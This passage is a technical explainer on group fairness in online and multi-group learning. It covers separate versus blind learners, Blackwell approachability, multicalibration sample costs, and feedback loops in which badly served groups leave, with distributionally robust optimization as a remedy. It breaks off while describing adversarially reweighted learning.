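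The guarantee holds once each group has had enough cases. For d experts and a tolerance of α, the proof by Blum and colleagues sets the learning rate to at most α/6 and needs at least 36 × ln(d)/α² cases per group. With two experts and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, that is about 10,000 cases per group. The sharper analysis in *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* needs about 280 if the designer knows each group's size in advance and can set the learning rate accordingly. If the learning rate instead falls as cases accumulate, the designer doesn't need to know the sizes, but each group needs about 620 cases.

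Using a separate learner for each group raises the guaranteed limit on total regret, because each copy has to find the best expert for itself. The limit grows with the square root of the number of groups, so with ten equally large groups it is about three times as high as a single learner's.

In practice, experts will be only nearly fair. If each expert's error rates in the two groups differ by at most κ, then by the same proof the learner's gap is at most α + κ. The experts' unfairness therefore adds κ to the bound, regardless of how long the learner runs or how many experts there are.

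### What a single blind learner does

Blum and colleagues also describe a sequence on which one shared copy of the same method makes error rates almost as unequal as possible. The sequence has four phases of equal length, and in each phase one of two experts is always right and the other always wrong. Blum and colleagues give no figures for this sequence, so the ones below come from a separate calculation of expected mistakes, using multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 cases per phase.

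| Phase | Group that arrives | Expert that is right | Mistakes, one blind learner | Mistakes, a learner for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | First | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | B | Second | 994 | 7 |
| 3 | A | Second | 7 | 994 |
| 4 | B | First | 994 | 994 |
| Error rate in A | | | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| Error rate in B | | | 99.4% | 50.0% |

The blind learner starts phase 1 by giving the experts equal weight. Within a few dozen cases it follows the first expert almost every time, so it makes about 7 mistakes in the whole phase.

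When group B arrives in phase 2, the second expert becomes the right one to follow. But the first expert has made 1,000 fewer mistakes, and each case reduces that lead by only one. After 900 cases the lead is 100, and the chance that the learner follows the second expert is less than one in 30,000. That chance becomes substantial only in the last few dozen cases, so the learner gets 994 of the 1,000 cases wrong.

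By the end of phase 2 the lead is gone, so phase 3 begins with an even split, as phase 1 did. The second expert is still right, so the learner soon follows it, and group A benefits. In phase 4 group B arrives again just as the better expert changes, and the learner again needs the whole phase to erase a lead of 1,000.

When each group has its own learner, the two learners have different histories. Group A's learner gets no data from phase 2, so it starts phase 3 with the full lead for the first expert and makes 994 mistakes. Group B's learner does well in phase 2 and then has the same problem in phase 4.

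Each expert is wrong on exactly half of each group's cases, so each is fair on its own. The better expert makes 2,000 mistakes, and the learners in both columns make 2,001 (table entries are rounded). An auditor who checked only total accuracy could not tell the two systems apart. The only difference is that separate learning moves about 987 mistakes from group B to group A.

The calculation uses one learning rate, but for any gap below 100 points the theorem covers every learner with vanishing approximate regret whose choice depends only on the difference between the experts' total mistakes. Each group B case arrives when that difference is the same as it was for some group A case, but the other expert is right. The learner's chances of a mistake on the two cases therefore add up to one, so the better it does on A, the worse it does on B.

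Few real experts are always right or always wrong. If the better expert in each phase errs on 20% of cases and the worse one on 40%, the same argument gives a long-run gap of about 20 percentage points, the difference between the experts' error rates.

### What has to change to produce the gap

In the four-phase sequence, the gap comes entirely from when each group arrives. If the better expert changed at the same times but the two groups arrived in random order, the blind learner would make just as many mistakes, but its error rate would be 50% in each group. Group B has a higher error rate because its members arrive whenever the learner still favors the expert that has become worse.

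In the recession sequence behind the impossibility result for false negative rates, the groups do arrive at random, but group B's repayment rate changes. The sequence also produces a gap in overall error rates. A blind no-regret learner errs on 37.5% of group A and 12.5% of group B, even though refusing everyone errs on half of each group and the scoring rule errs on a quarter of each.

Blum and colleagues say that their negative results for overall error rates require an adversary who controls the order in which groups arrive. The near-total gap in the four-phase sequence does depend on that order, but the 25-point gap in the recession sequence does not. However, their definition requires experts to be fair on every sequence, and the refuse-all rule is not, because its overall error rate for each group is that group's base rate. It counts as fair here only because the two groups' base rates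 match over the whole sequence. The experts in the four-phase sequence are likewise fair only over the whole sequence.

### Learners that adapt faster

A learner can do well on the four-phase sequence without seeing the group. If the blind learner reset its weights to an even split at the start of every phase, it would make about 7 mistakes per phase, or 27 in total, and its error rate would be 0.7% in both groups. It would be as accurate for group B as the ordinary blind learner is for group A.

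A real learner gets no signal for when to reset. Even without one, methods with low shifting regret do nearly as well as the best sequence of experts that switches a few times, and designers usually prefer them for changing data. Blum and colleagues proved that these methods can't guarantee equal overall error rates, even when each group has its own copy.

The proof uses a sequence in which all of group A's cases come first. The adversary chooses each of these cases so that the expert the learner currently favors is wrong, and the learner errs on at least half of them. Group B's cases are easier. First one expert is always wrong, for as many cases as it got wrong in group A, and then the same happens with the other expert. Each expert has equal error rates across the groups, and switching between them at the right moments avoids every mistake on B. A learner with low shifting regret therefore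 makes very few mistakes on B, and the gap between its error rates on the two groups approaches 50 percentage points.

With 2,000 cases in each group and a learning rate of 0.1, the error rates for two kinds of separate learner are as follows.

| Separate learner for each group | Error rate in A | Error rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 51% | 50% |
| Multiplicative weights, with B's copy reset when the better expert changes | 51% | 0.7% |

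A single blind learner with low shifting regret would not help, since group A's hard cases all come before group B's easy ones and the learner would err on them at much the same rates. Blum and colleagues conclude that a learner meant to keep error rates equal should be good but not too good.

### Equality through worse service

In this last example, the groups' error rates are equal because group B's learner does not adapt. It makes nearly 1,000 avoidable mistakes, and group A gains nothing from them. Philosophers call the complaint about such cases the levelling-down objection. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), following Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp, argues that reducing inequality is not desirable if the only way to do it is to bring the better-off group down to the other's level. It proposes a rule that avoids this problem by requiring equal benefits across groups while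 leaving no group worse off than it would be without any fairness requirement.

The four-phase sequence is a harder case because separate learning helps one group as much as it hurts the other. Group A's error rate rises from 0.7% to 50%, and group B's falls from 99.4% to 50%. A strict floor would forbid this, since A does worse than under the blind learner. But the blind learner's low error rate on group A depends on group B's cases, which use up the old lead each time so that A can start from an even split. Blum and colleagues call it morally objectionable to use one group for experimentation that improves the service to another. Separate learners prevent that because the errors made in learning about a group fall on that group. This argument for separate learners is much weaker if a learner that adapts faster is available, because on this sequence that learner would serve group A as well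 as the blind learner does and group B far better than either blind or separate learning.

Something similar has happened in practice, with access to ads instead of error rates. In 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case over its delivery of housing ads by agreeing to bring the mix of people who see each ad, by sex and estimated race, closer to the mix of people the advertiser could have reached. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that Meta could meet the terms by showing an ad less to the groups that see it most, without showing it more to anyone. Compliance also depends on the number of views instead of the number of people, so showing an ad repeatedly to the same users can help Meta comply.

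They then ran pairs of campaigns for the same ad, with and without Meta's correction. The correction reduced the disparities but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a given budget reached fewer people. An alternative that split the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. The worse service therefore resulted from how Meta built the correction, and equality did not require it. Likewise, equal error rates alone can't show whether a learner's designer closed the gap by serving one group better or another worse.

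### What equal overall error rates leave out

Overall error rates can be equal even when there is obvious discrimination, as Blum and colleagues acknowledge with an example about college admissions. Suppose two ethnic groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom are qualified. A racist admissions officer admits everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The officer is wrong about 50 people in each group, so the overall error rates are equal, but the false negative rate is 0% in one group and 100% in the other.

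The paper recommends equal overall error rates only where all mistakes are about equally harmful, and suggests speech recognition, recommender systems and online advertising. Lending doesn't fit, because a refused good borrower and an approved defaulter are harmed in different ways. In the recession sequence, separate learners misclassify about 25% of each group but refuse good borrowers in group B at twice the rate of those in group A.

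The guarantee also doesn't cover experts that are unfair to begin with. Suppose the best expert for group A is wrong 10% of the time on A, and the best expert for group B is wrong 25% of the time on B. Each copy of multiplicative weights does about as well as its own group's best expert and no better, which keeps error rates equal when the experts are fair but here leaves a gap of about 15 points.

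*Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* criticizes the 2018 work's definition of a fair expert because it compares error rates only over the whole sequence, so an expert can make all its mistakes on one group early and still count as fair. Halfway through the four-phase sequence, the first expert has been right about every member of group A and wrong about every member of group B. The paper proposes requiring an expert's error rates to match at every point in time. Under that definition, separate learners with a falling learning rate also have nearly equal error rates at every point, once each group has had enough cases. The stricter definition would disqualify the experts in both sequences that produce the large gaps here. The paper acknowledges that this definition may be impossible to meet exactly and leaves the approximate version for later work.

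### Later extensions and tests

A learner can keep error rates nearly equal across groups and still adapt to some extent. *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* shows that many adaptive methods never do much better than the best expert. These include methods that don't know how long the sequence will be and methods whose regret shrinks when the best expert makes few mistakes. With a standard falling learning rate, a learner choosing among d experts over T cases can make at most ½√(T × ln d) fewer mistakes than the best expert. For two experts and 2,000 cases, that is 19 mistakes, or less than one percentage point. Such methods can therefore run separately for each group and keep the groups' error rates nearly equal.

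The paper also found that a learner of this kind does best relative to two experts when one is wrong for the first half of the sequence and the other for the second half, apart from two rounds in the middle when neither is wrong. Each group's cases in the four-phase sequence follow almost exactly this pattern, so even on the most favorable data the learner performs close to the best expert.

Many methods save computation by replacing each loss with a straight-line approximation, and this shortcut breaks the pattern. The paper applies it to forecasting a sequence of zeros followed by an equal number of ones, with half the squared error as the loss. The best fixed forecast is one half, which has a loss of 1/8 per case, and the shortcut's loss is lower by at least 3/64 per case in the long run. A designer who used the shortcut for each group would get more accurate forecasts but could no longer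 rely on the argument for equal error rates.

Using a separate learner for each group also assumes that each person belongs to exactly one group. If groups overlap, as sex and age groups do, a person belongs to several groups whose learners may disagree. Blum and Lykouris dealt with this using "sleeping experts", which predict on some cases and abstain on the rest. They aimed to do nearly as well on each group as that group's best rule. This is possible for overall error, but it can be impossible for the plain average of the false negative and false positive rates, even when the data don't change. Overall error is also the easier measure in the 2018 results.

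Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2023), in *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret*, made the approach practical for large families of rules, such as all linear models. They run one no-regret learner for each group, and a second method chooses among the learners for the current person's groups. The regret on each group is at most the regret of that group's own learner plus a term that grows with the square root of the number of cases in the group.

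Acharya and colleagues compared the group-aware method with a single online linear regression for everyone. They tested both on predicting medical costs, with groups by age, sex and smoking, and on predicting income from census data. The group-aware method had consistently lower regret on each group. On some groups its regret was negative, meaning that it predicted better than the best single linear model for that group. The researchers explain that many people belong to several groups, so the method combines several linear models when it predicts for them.

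These results support separate learning as a way to serve each group well, but they don't test whether it makes error rates equal. The equality proof has to rule out negative regret. Some groups' costs or incomes may also be harder to predict with a linear model, so a method can have low regret on every group and still make much larger errors on one of them.

*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) applies the same idea to fixed populations. For every group above a minimum size, its method finds the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on that group's past cases. It then uses sleeping experts to combine these rules into a predictor that does nearly as well on each group as the group's own rule.

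## Can a learner that sees a person's features but not the group do well by every group?

A learner that sees a person's features but not the group can do well by every group if the features reveal the group, or if the group makes no difference once the features are known. Otherwise it may fail one of the groups no matter how much data it has. The online learners discussed so far decided how much to trust each expert without looking at the person. A learner that looks at the features can adapt its decision to the person and also try to infer the group.

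Evgenii Chzhen, Christophe Giraud and Gilles Stoltz analyzed this kind of learner in *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability*. Each round of their game has three steps:

1. A person arrives at random from a fixed population, with features x and group s.
2. The learner sees x and picks an action, such as approving a loan. At the same time an adversary picks the outcome, seeing either x alone or both x and s.
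3. The learner finds out its payoff and the person's group.

The learner therefore does not see a person's group when it makes a decision, but it gets every group label afterwards. The mix of features and groups stays fixed, and the learner has to estimate it. The outcomes can follow any pattern and change at any time.

### Blackwell's condition

Each round's payoff is a list of numbers, one for each quantity the designer wants to track. A lender that wants equal average forecasts for two groups would keep one number per group. The designer also chooses a target set, which contains every acceptable list of averages. The learner succeeds if its average payoff approaches the target set over time, whatever the adversary does.

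The statistician David Blackwell worked out in 1956 when this is possible in a game without features. Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz extended his condition to features and groups:

for every plan q there is a plan p such that the population average of m(p(x), q(x, s), x, s) lies in C

The payoff is m, and C is the target set, which must be closed and convex (no dents or holes). The adversary's plan q gives its probability of choosing each outcome for each kind of person, and the learner's plan p gives its probability of taking each action for each combination of features. If the adversary can't see the group, q depends on x alone.

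Suppose the adversary had to announce its plan before each round. If the learner would have a good reply to every plan, it can reach the target even without the announcement. If some plan has no good reply, the adversary can follow it in every round and keep the average payoff a fixed distance from the target. The condition reduces a question about endless sequences to a question about one round in which the learner knows the probabilities of the adversary's moves.

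The proof also gives a method. After each round, the learner finds the point in the target set nearest to its average payoff so far, then chooses the plan that pushes the average toward that point even in the worst case. If the learner knows the population, the distance between the average and the target set shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. It shrinks more slowly if the learner has to estimate the population.

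### When group-wise regret can vanish

Group-wise regret is regret counted separately on each group's cases. Here, the learner is compared only with the best single action for each group, such as approving everyone. A learner that sees the group can keep this regret low by running a separate learner for each group.

A blind learner can drive its group-wise regret to zero if the group affects neither the payoffs nor the outcomes once the features are known. It can also do so if no combination of features occurs in both groups, because it can then work out everyone's group. Otherwise, the adversary can sometimes keep the regret from going to zero.

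For example, suppose the adversary sees the group and makes everyone in group A repay and everyone in group B default. Approving everyone then makes no errors on A, and refusing everyone makes no errors on B. To have no regret on either group, the learner would have to approve all of A and refuse all of B, but it can't do this if some combination of features occurs in both groups.

Say the only feature is car ownership, and 70% of A and 30% of B own a car. A learner that approves only car owners errs on 30% of each group. Other rules can move errors from one group to the other, but they can't reduce the total, because

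error rate in A + error rate in B = 1 − (share of A approved − share of B approved)

and no blind rule can make the two approval shares differ by more than 40 points. The two error rates therefore always add up to at least 60%. Nothing in this example changes over time. The learner can know the whole pattern after a few dozen cases and still fail, as the blind bank did when one feature had opposite meanings in groups C and D.

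In the paper's other counter-example, the adversary doesn't see the group, but one group gains from every "yes" and the other from every "no". A clinic would have this problem if it had to choose the language of a letter without knowing which patients read only Spanish.

### A trade-off set by the distance between the groups

In these examples the damage depends on how much the two groups' features overlap, which is measured by the total variation distance between the groups. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of feature combinations, between the shares of the two groups that fall in the set. It is 0 if the groups have the same mix of features and 1 if they have no combination in common. When car ownership is the only feature, the distance is 0.4, so if the groups are equally large, the best guess of a random person's group from car ownership is right 70% of the time.

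Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz used this distance to describe a learner that forecasts each person's chance of a positive outcome. The learner aims for calibration within each group and for the same average forecast in both groups, a weak form of demographic parity. To measure calibration error, they take the gap, within each group, between each forecast and the share of people given that forecast who turn out positive. They average the gaps over the group's members and add the two groups' averages.

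Let D be the distance between the groups. A blind learner's average forecasts for the two groups can never differ by more than D, so the designer can set the permitted difference at τ × D, with τ between 0 and 1. The smallest calibration error that the learner can guarantee, apart from a small rounding error, is

- 1 − τ × D if outcomes can depend on the group directly,
- (1 − τ) × D if outcomes depend on the group only through the features.

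For a distance of 0.4 this gives:

| Permitted difference in average forecasts | Outcomes can depend on the group directly | Outcomes depend only on features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 (no real constraint) | 0.6 | About 0 |

The 0.6 comes from the same plan as before, in which all of A repays and all of B defaults. The best reply is to forecast 1 for car owners and 0 for everyone else. The forecast is then completely wrong for 30% of each group, which gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

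Ordinary training for accuracy would do worse. With equally large groups, 70% of car owners and 30% of non-owners repay, so the learner would forecast 0.7 and 0.3. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated across the whole population, but their group-wise calibration error is 0.84.

When outcomes depend only on the features, the learner can forecast the true chance for each combination of features, and the forecasts are calibrated in both groups. Calibration is lost only if the designer also wants the average forecast to be the same in both groups. Suppose all car owners repay and nobody else does, so 70% of A and 30% of B repay. Forecasting 0.5 for everyone makes the averages equal, but the forecasts are 0.2 too low on average for A and 0.2 too high for B.

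In *An Approachability Perspective on Fair Online Learning*, a talk on the same results, Chzhen (2025) describes a lottery that achieves the intermediate rows of the table. With probability τ, the learner gives the best unconstrained forecast, and otherwise it gives everyone the same forecast. He also points out that the designer doesn't know the distance beforehand, so the learner has to estimate its own target. It does this in phases that double in length, using a slightly enlarged target set that very probably contains the true one.

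The figure of 0.6 is a worst case, in which everyone in one group repays and nobody in the other does. Few real groups differ that much. If people with the same features were 10 percentage points more likely to repay in A than in B, the smallest possible error would be 0.06. Better proxies for group also lower the error. With the postcodes from the earlier lending example, where 90% of each group live in areas where their group is the majority, the distance is 0.8 and the worst-case error is 0.2.

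### Groups that the features define

Multi-group learning avoids the hidden-group problem by defining a group as a set of feature combinations, so the learner knows everyone's groups before it predicts. The groups can overlap. Blum and Lykouris, and Acharya and colleagues, assume that the learner sees every group a person belongs to. The learner is group-blind only if these groups are defined by features such as postcode, rather than by race or sex.

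Protecting postcode groups gives some protection to the racial groups concentrated in them. Deng and colleagues point out that a rich enough family of groups covers every subgroup that closely matches one of its members, but the match has to be very close. Suppose 10% of a racial group live outside the postcodes where the group is concentrated, and the people of other races living in those postcodes equal another 10% of the group's size. A guarantee for the postcodes then applies to the racial group only with up to 20 percentage points added to the error rate.

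Blum and Lykouris's sleeping-experts method makes a separate copy of each rule for each group, and each copy predicts only for that group's members. On a group with n members, the learner makes at most about √(n × ln N) more mistakes than the group's best rule, where N is the number of copies. With 100 groups and 100 rules for each, N is 10,000. Leaving out constant factors, the learner then makes up to about 300 extra mistakes on a group of 10,000 people, or 3% of its cases. For a group of 100 people the bound is 30%, which guarantees very little.

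Blum and Lykouris also adapt the method to lenders, which see outcomes only for the people they approve. The simplest version divides the applicants into blocks and approves one random person in each block to observe the outcome. With a million applicants, each block has 100 people, so the lender approves 10,000 people as an experiment. The bound on extra mistakes then grows with the total number of applicants and may be useless for a small group. Two other versions avoid this problem. One runs a separate learner for every combination of groups, and the number of combinations can double with each group added. The other adjusts the length of the blocks to the sizes of the groups, but its bound on extra mistakes grows faster with group size.

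The original method also must track every copy of every rule, while the version by Acharya and colleagues keeps only one learner per group. Even one learner per group is impossible if there are too many groups to list, such as every group that a threshold on some combination of age, income and other attributes could pick out. Deng and colleagues use an optimization routine that searches for a group and a rule together instead of going through them all.

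No efficient method of this kind works on every possible sequence. Deng and colleagues therefore assume that people's features arrive with some randomness, or that the learner sees a list of possible future features in advance. In the random version, the bound on extra mistakes depends on the total number of cases. For a million cases and fairly simple families of groups and rules (10 on the standard measure of complexity, VC dimension), the bound is roughly 3,200 even under the most favorable kind of randomness. For a group of 10,000 people, that is about a third of the group's cases.

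### Why the guarantee covers only overall error

Blum and Lykouris's proof that such a guarantee can be impossible for the average of the false negative and false positive rates uses two groups of 100 people, 20 of whom belong to both:

| | Only in A | In both | Only in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Truly negative | 0 | 10 | 80 |

Nothing about the 20 shared people shows which of them are positive. One rule for group A marks its own 80 people positive and the shared people negative. It misses 10 of A's 90 positives and has no false positives, so A's two error rates average 5.6%. The mirror-image rule for group B marks the shared people positive and has the same average.

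With a single predictor for both groups, the only choice is the probability p of marking a shared person positive. All ten of A's truly negative members are shared, so A's false positive rate is p. All ten of B's truly positive members are shared, so B's false negative rate is 1 − p. One of these rates is at least 50%, so in at least one group the average of the false positive and false negative rates is 25% or more, over four times the average under that group's own rule. If p is one half, the average is 28% in both groups.

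The same conflict arises under any fixed, positive weights on the two rates. It does not arise for overall error, because each mistake on a shared person adds one percentage point to both groups' error rates. But a false positive on a shared person raises A's false positive rate by a tenth and B's by a ninetieth. The learner in this example already knows everyone's groups and has unlimited data, so group labels can't resolve the conflict. If the groups did not overlap, the learner could use a separate rule for each.

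### The cost of covering many groups

Several papers from 2026 measure how much harder it is to serve many groups than one. According to *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, the number of cases that a learner needs to come within ε of the best rule for every group is of the order of

(complexity of the groups + complexity of the rules + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The paper proves that no method can do with fewer, apart from a constant factor. Without groups, the first term disappears, so covering a family of groups as complex as the rules themselves takes roughly twice the data. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) proves that the cost of many groups remains even if the learner has only two rules, "always yes" and "always no". The unavoidable extra error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the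 number of groups, so going from 20 groups to 1,000 raises it by about half.

Some guarantees hold with high probability for any one group, while stronger ones hold with high probability for all groups at once. The main guarantee in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) is of the weaker kind. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) shows that the stronger kind can require more data, because the learner has to see members of every group. If 100 groups are equally common, the learner needs about 100 cases on average to see a member of a particular group, but about 520 to see a member of every group.

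Overlap between groups can raise error rates much more in a small, fixed set of people. In *The price of multi-group transductive learning*, Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026) study a learner that is given the features of n people and the outcomes of all but one of them, and has to predict the missing outcome. They compare its error rate on each group with the rate it could reach if it only had to do well on that group. With k overlapping groups, its rate on some group can be (k − 1)/2 times as high, or five times with 11 groups. If the groups don't overlap, the learner can match the single-group rate on every group. For people drawn at random from a fixed population, the ratio of the two rates is at most a power of the logarithm of n, however many groups there are.

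Multicalibration, the corresponding standard for scores, requires a score to be calibrated within every group on a list, which may be long and include overlapping groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) found that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ cases, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. For an error of 0.01, that means a million cases instead of 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Ordinary calibration needs fewer cases because the learner can give everyone the same score, the overall share of positives. For some families of groups, shortcuts like this don't work, and the learner must estimate nearly every person's chance of being positive separately.

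The larger sample requirement applies when the number of groups grows, even slowly, as the permitted error shrinks. With a fixed list of k groups, the learner can divide people into at most 2^k cells and estimate one average in each, so the number of examples needed again grows like 1/ε². A lender concerned with sex and two age groups therefore doesn't need the larger sample.

The usual error measure for multicalibration weights each group by its share of the population. A group that makes up 1% of the population can have a weighted error of at most 0.01, so a bound of 0.01 doesn't protect it. Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz use a measure that divides by the group's share, which avoids this problem.

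*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows that when data can arrive in any order, no learner can guarantee that every group's total calibration error over T cases grows more slowly than T^(2/3). Ordinary calibration allows slower growth. The proof needs only three non-overlapping groups if membership can depend on the learner's own forecast: people whose chances the learner clearly overstates, people whose chances it clearly understates, and everyone else. For a fixed number of groups that depend only on features, multicalibration is about as hard as ordinary calibration.

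### Predicting a group well and predicting groups equally

Blum and Lykouris chose their goal because many people only want an accurate prediction. For example, a student wants a place in an honors class only if they can keep up, and a patient wants a drug only if it will help. Blum and Lykouris accept that equal error rates may make more sense in criminal justice, where a defendant's interest can conflict with accurate prediction.

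A rule can have low group-wise regret and still have unequal error rates across groups. In the credit-band example, the same rule was the most accurate for both groups, so it had no group-wise regret, but it refused good borrowers in one group more than three times as often as in the other.

Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz give a similar example for overall error. In a version with car ownership, every car owner repays and everyone else repays with probability just above one half. The best decision is then to approve every applicant, so knowing the group would not help. But the lender errs on about 15% of A and 35% of B, and to equalize these rates it would have to deliberately make worse decisions for A.

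Group-wise regret reflects the kind of harm that ignoring the group can cause. A learner with low group-wise regret could not leave a small minority with twice the error rate of the best rule for that group, as the blind bank did with group D. If the only objection to blindness is that it applies the wrong pattern to a minority, low group-wise regret is therefore closer to the right standard than equal error rates. It does not address the objection that good borrowers in one group are refused more often.

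Low group-wise regret also means little if the comparison rules are poor. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove that a predictor can do at least as well as every rule in a family, under each of many measures of loss, and still be badly wrong on average. For example, suppose half of all people are positive, in a pattern that no rule in the family can detect. A predictor that scores every positive person 1 and every negative person 0.5 beats every rule in the family, but its average score is 0.75, while the true share of positives is 0.5.

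Blum and Lykouris found a related weakness in their own method. In their example, one group is the whole population and the other is half of it. A general rule is always wrong on the smaller group and always right on everyone else, and each group also has its own rule, which is wrong 20% of the time. The best combination uses the smaller group's rule for its members and the general rule for everyone else, and is wrong on 10% of people. The sleeping-experts method is wrong on at least 15%, because it evaluates the general rule by its errors across the whole population and stops relying on it. This satisfies the guarantee, since the whole population's own rule is wrong on 20%, but the population would be better off if that rule had never been included. Running a separate learner for every combination of groups solves the problem. Blum and Lykouris left open whether a method could solve it without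 going through every combination.

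## What happens when badly served groups leave, and when nobody records the groups?

When members of a badly served group leave, a learner that minimizes average error gets less data from that group and serves those who remain even worse. If nobody records the groups, the people running the system may not notice, because the average error among current users can fall while this happens. Training for the worst-served part of the population can stop this cycle without group labels. But it also gives extra weight to bad data, and nobody can check whether it helped a particular group without some information about who belongs to it.

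In the recession sequence of Blum and colleagues, the mix of groups stayed the same whatever the learner did. Here the learner's errors affect who remains in the next round.

### How a small lead becomes a large one

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service that retrains its predictor every round on its current users, without seeing their groups. The size of each group follows

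users next round = users now × ν(the group's average loss) + new arrivals

The function ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises.

In one of their examples, two groups want opposite things. Suppose an audiobook app picks one reading speed for everyone. On some scale, group A wants a speed of 1 and group B wants −1, and a user's loss is the squared distance between the speed they want and the speed they get. The speed that minimizes average loss is the average of the speeds current users want. If the groups are equally large, that speed is 0 and everyone's loss is 1. Suppose also that each round, a share e^(−loss) of users stay, which is 37% here, and each group gains 1,000 new users. Each group then settles at 1,582 users.

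Hashimoto and colleagues worked out when such an even split is unstable, so that a small imbalance grows. For k equally large groups with the same loss R, it is unstable if

ρ > k × (1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R))

The number ρ measures how strongly training reacts to the mix of users. It is large when a slight shift toward one group makes the predictor much worse for another. The slope −ν′(R) measures how quickly retention drops as loss rises. In the app, ρ is 4 and the right-hand side is 3.44, so the even split is unstable. The table applies the model's equations to an app that starts with 1,600 users in A and 1,500 in B.

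| Round | Users in A | Users in B | B's share | Speed | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 1,500 | 48% | 0.03 | 0.94 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1,731 | 1,462 | 46% | 0.08 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| 20 | 2,053 | 1,317 | 39% | 0.22 | 0.61 | 1.48 |
| 30 | 3,281 | 1,139 | 26% | 0.48 | 0.27 | 2.20 |
| 40 | 6,993 | 1,055 | 13% | 0.74 | 0.07 | 3.02 |

The difference between the groups grows by about 10% per round. By round 40, only 5% of B's users stay from one round to the next, so nearly all of them are newcomers who will soon leave. The app's total number of users has grown from 3,100 to about 8,000, and its average loss has fallen from 1.00 to 0.46. A manager who watched only these two figures would think the app was improving.

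The spiral depends on how users react to bad service. If a share e^(−c × loss) of users stay, the even split is unstable only when c is below about 1.26. When users are more impatient, the even split is stable because so few stay that newcomers make up most of the user base, and in this model equal numbers arrive from each group however bad the service is. If unhappy users warned their friends, impatience could make the spiral worse instead. When loss is the plain distance instead of its square, no retention function makes the even split stable, because the best speed jumps to whatever the larger group wants.

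### Training for the worst-served part of the population

The remedy that Hashimoto and colleagues propose is distributionally robust optimization (DRO). The designer chooses α_min, the smallest share of users that a group might have, and the learner minimizes an upper limit on the average loss of every subpopulation at least that large. In practice it minimizes

η + C × √(average over all users of (loss − η)₊²)

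where (loss − η)₊ is the amount by which a user's loss exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't. The learner chooses η as well, to make the total as small as possible. Users with a loss below η then don't count at all, and larger losses count more than proportionally.

This limits every group's loss because a group's average loss is at most η plus its average excess over η, and the average excess is at most the square root of the average squared excess. If the group makes up a share α of users, its average squared excess is at most 1/α times that of all users, because the other users' squared excesses can't be negative. The limit therefore holds for every group with a share of at least α_min if C is 1/√α_min, which is 2.2 for a share of 20%. Hashimoto and colleagues use a larger value, √(2(1/α_min − 1)² + 1), which is 5.7 for the same share and makes the learner more cautious than necessary.

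In the audiobook app, DRO keeps the speed at 0 as long as α_min is no larger than either group's share, and both groups settle at 1,582 users. But after 40 rounds the app has about 3,200 users instead of 8,000, and A's users have a loss of 1 instead of 0.07. Hashimoto and colleagues defend this kind of choice with John Rawls's principle that a just arrangement makes the worst-off as well off as possible. They acknowledge the standard criticisms of Rawls, including that the principle is extremely risk-averse.

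The guarantee covers one round at a time. They also prove that it extends to all rounds if every group's loss stays low enough to keep each group's share from falling below α_min, but they concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice.

DRO's main weakness is that it can't distinguish a neglected group from bad records. Suppose everyone wants a speed of 0, but 5% of the app's records wrongly say 10. Ordinary training sets the speed to 0.5. DRO with an α_min of 5% sets it to 5, which raises each real user's loss from 0.25 to 25. Raising α_min to 20% lowers the speed only to 4.9.

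### The experiments, including text completion in two dialects

Hashimoto and colleagues first simulated a classifier for two groups whose data form separate clusters. One rule classifies both groups well, but the best rule for one group is right only half the time on the other. Users left in proportion to the classifier's mistakes on their group. With ordinary training, the classifier started out accurate for both groups, but small random differences grew, and in most runs one group's accuracy dropped quickly after about 300 rounds. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) kept that group's accuracy at about 80%, and at 75% even when the group made up only 1% of users.

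Their second experiment used tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, as identified by an earlier statistical method. They trained simple text-completion models on 366,361 tweets, with African-American English making up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the data, and used both ordinary training and DRO for each mix. They then paid 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each combination of model and dialect. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one model, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

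Hashimoto and colleagues put these answers into their model and simulated how the two user groups would change over time. DRO raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 70% to 85%, while the majority's figures fell slightly. Workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than with common words, so part of the gain may come from a mismatch between the training loss and what users want.

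This is decent evidence that people notice the difference in quality, but weaker evidence for the spiral. Nobody left a service, and the experimenters assigned each worker a dialect that the worker may not have spoken.

### Looking only for groups that a model can describe

DRO protects every subpopulation above a certain size, including meaningless ones. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, protect only subpopulations that a simple model can pick out from the features and the outcome. Their method, ARL, trains two models in turn. One makes the predictions, and the other, the adversary, looks for regions where those predictions are bad and gives each case a score between 0 and 1. The weight of a case in training is

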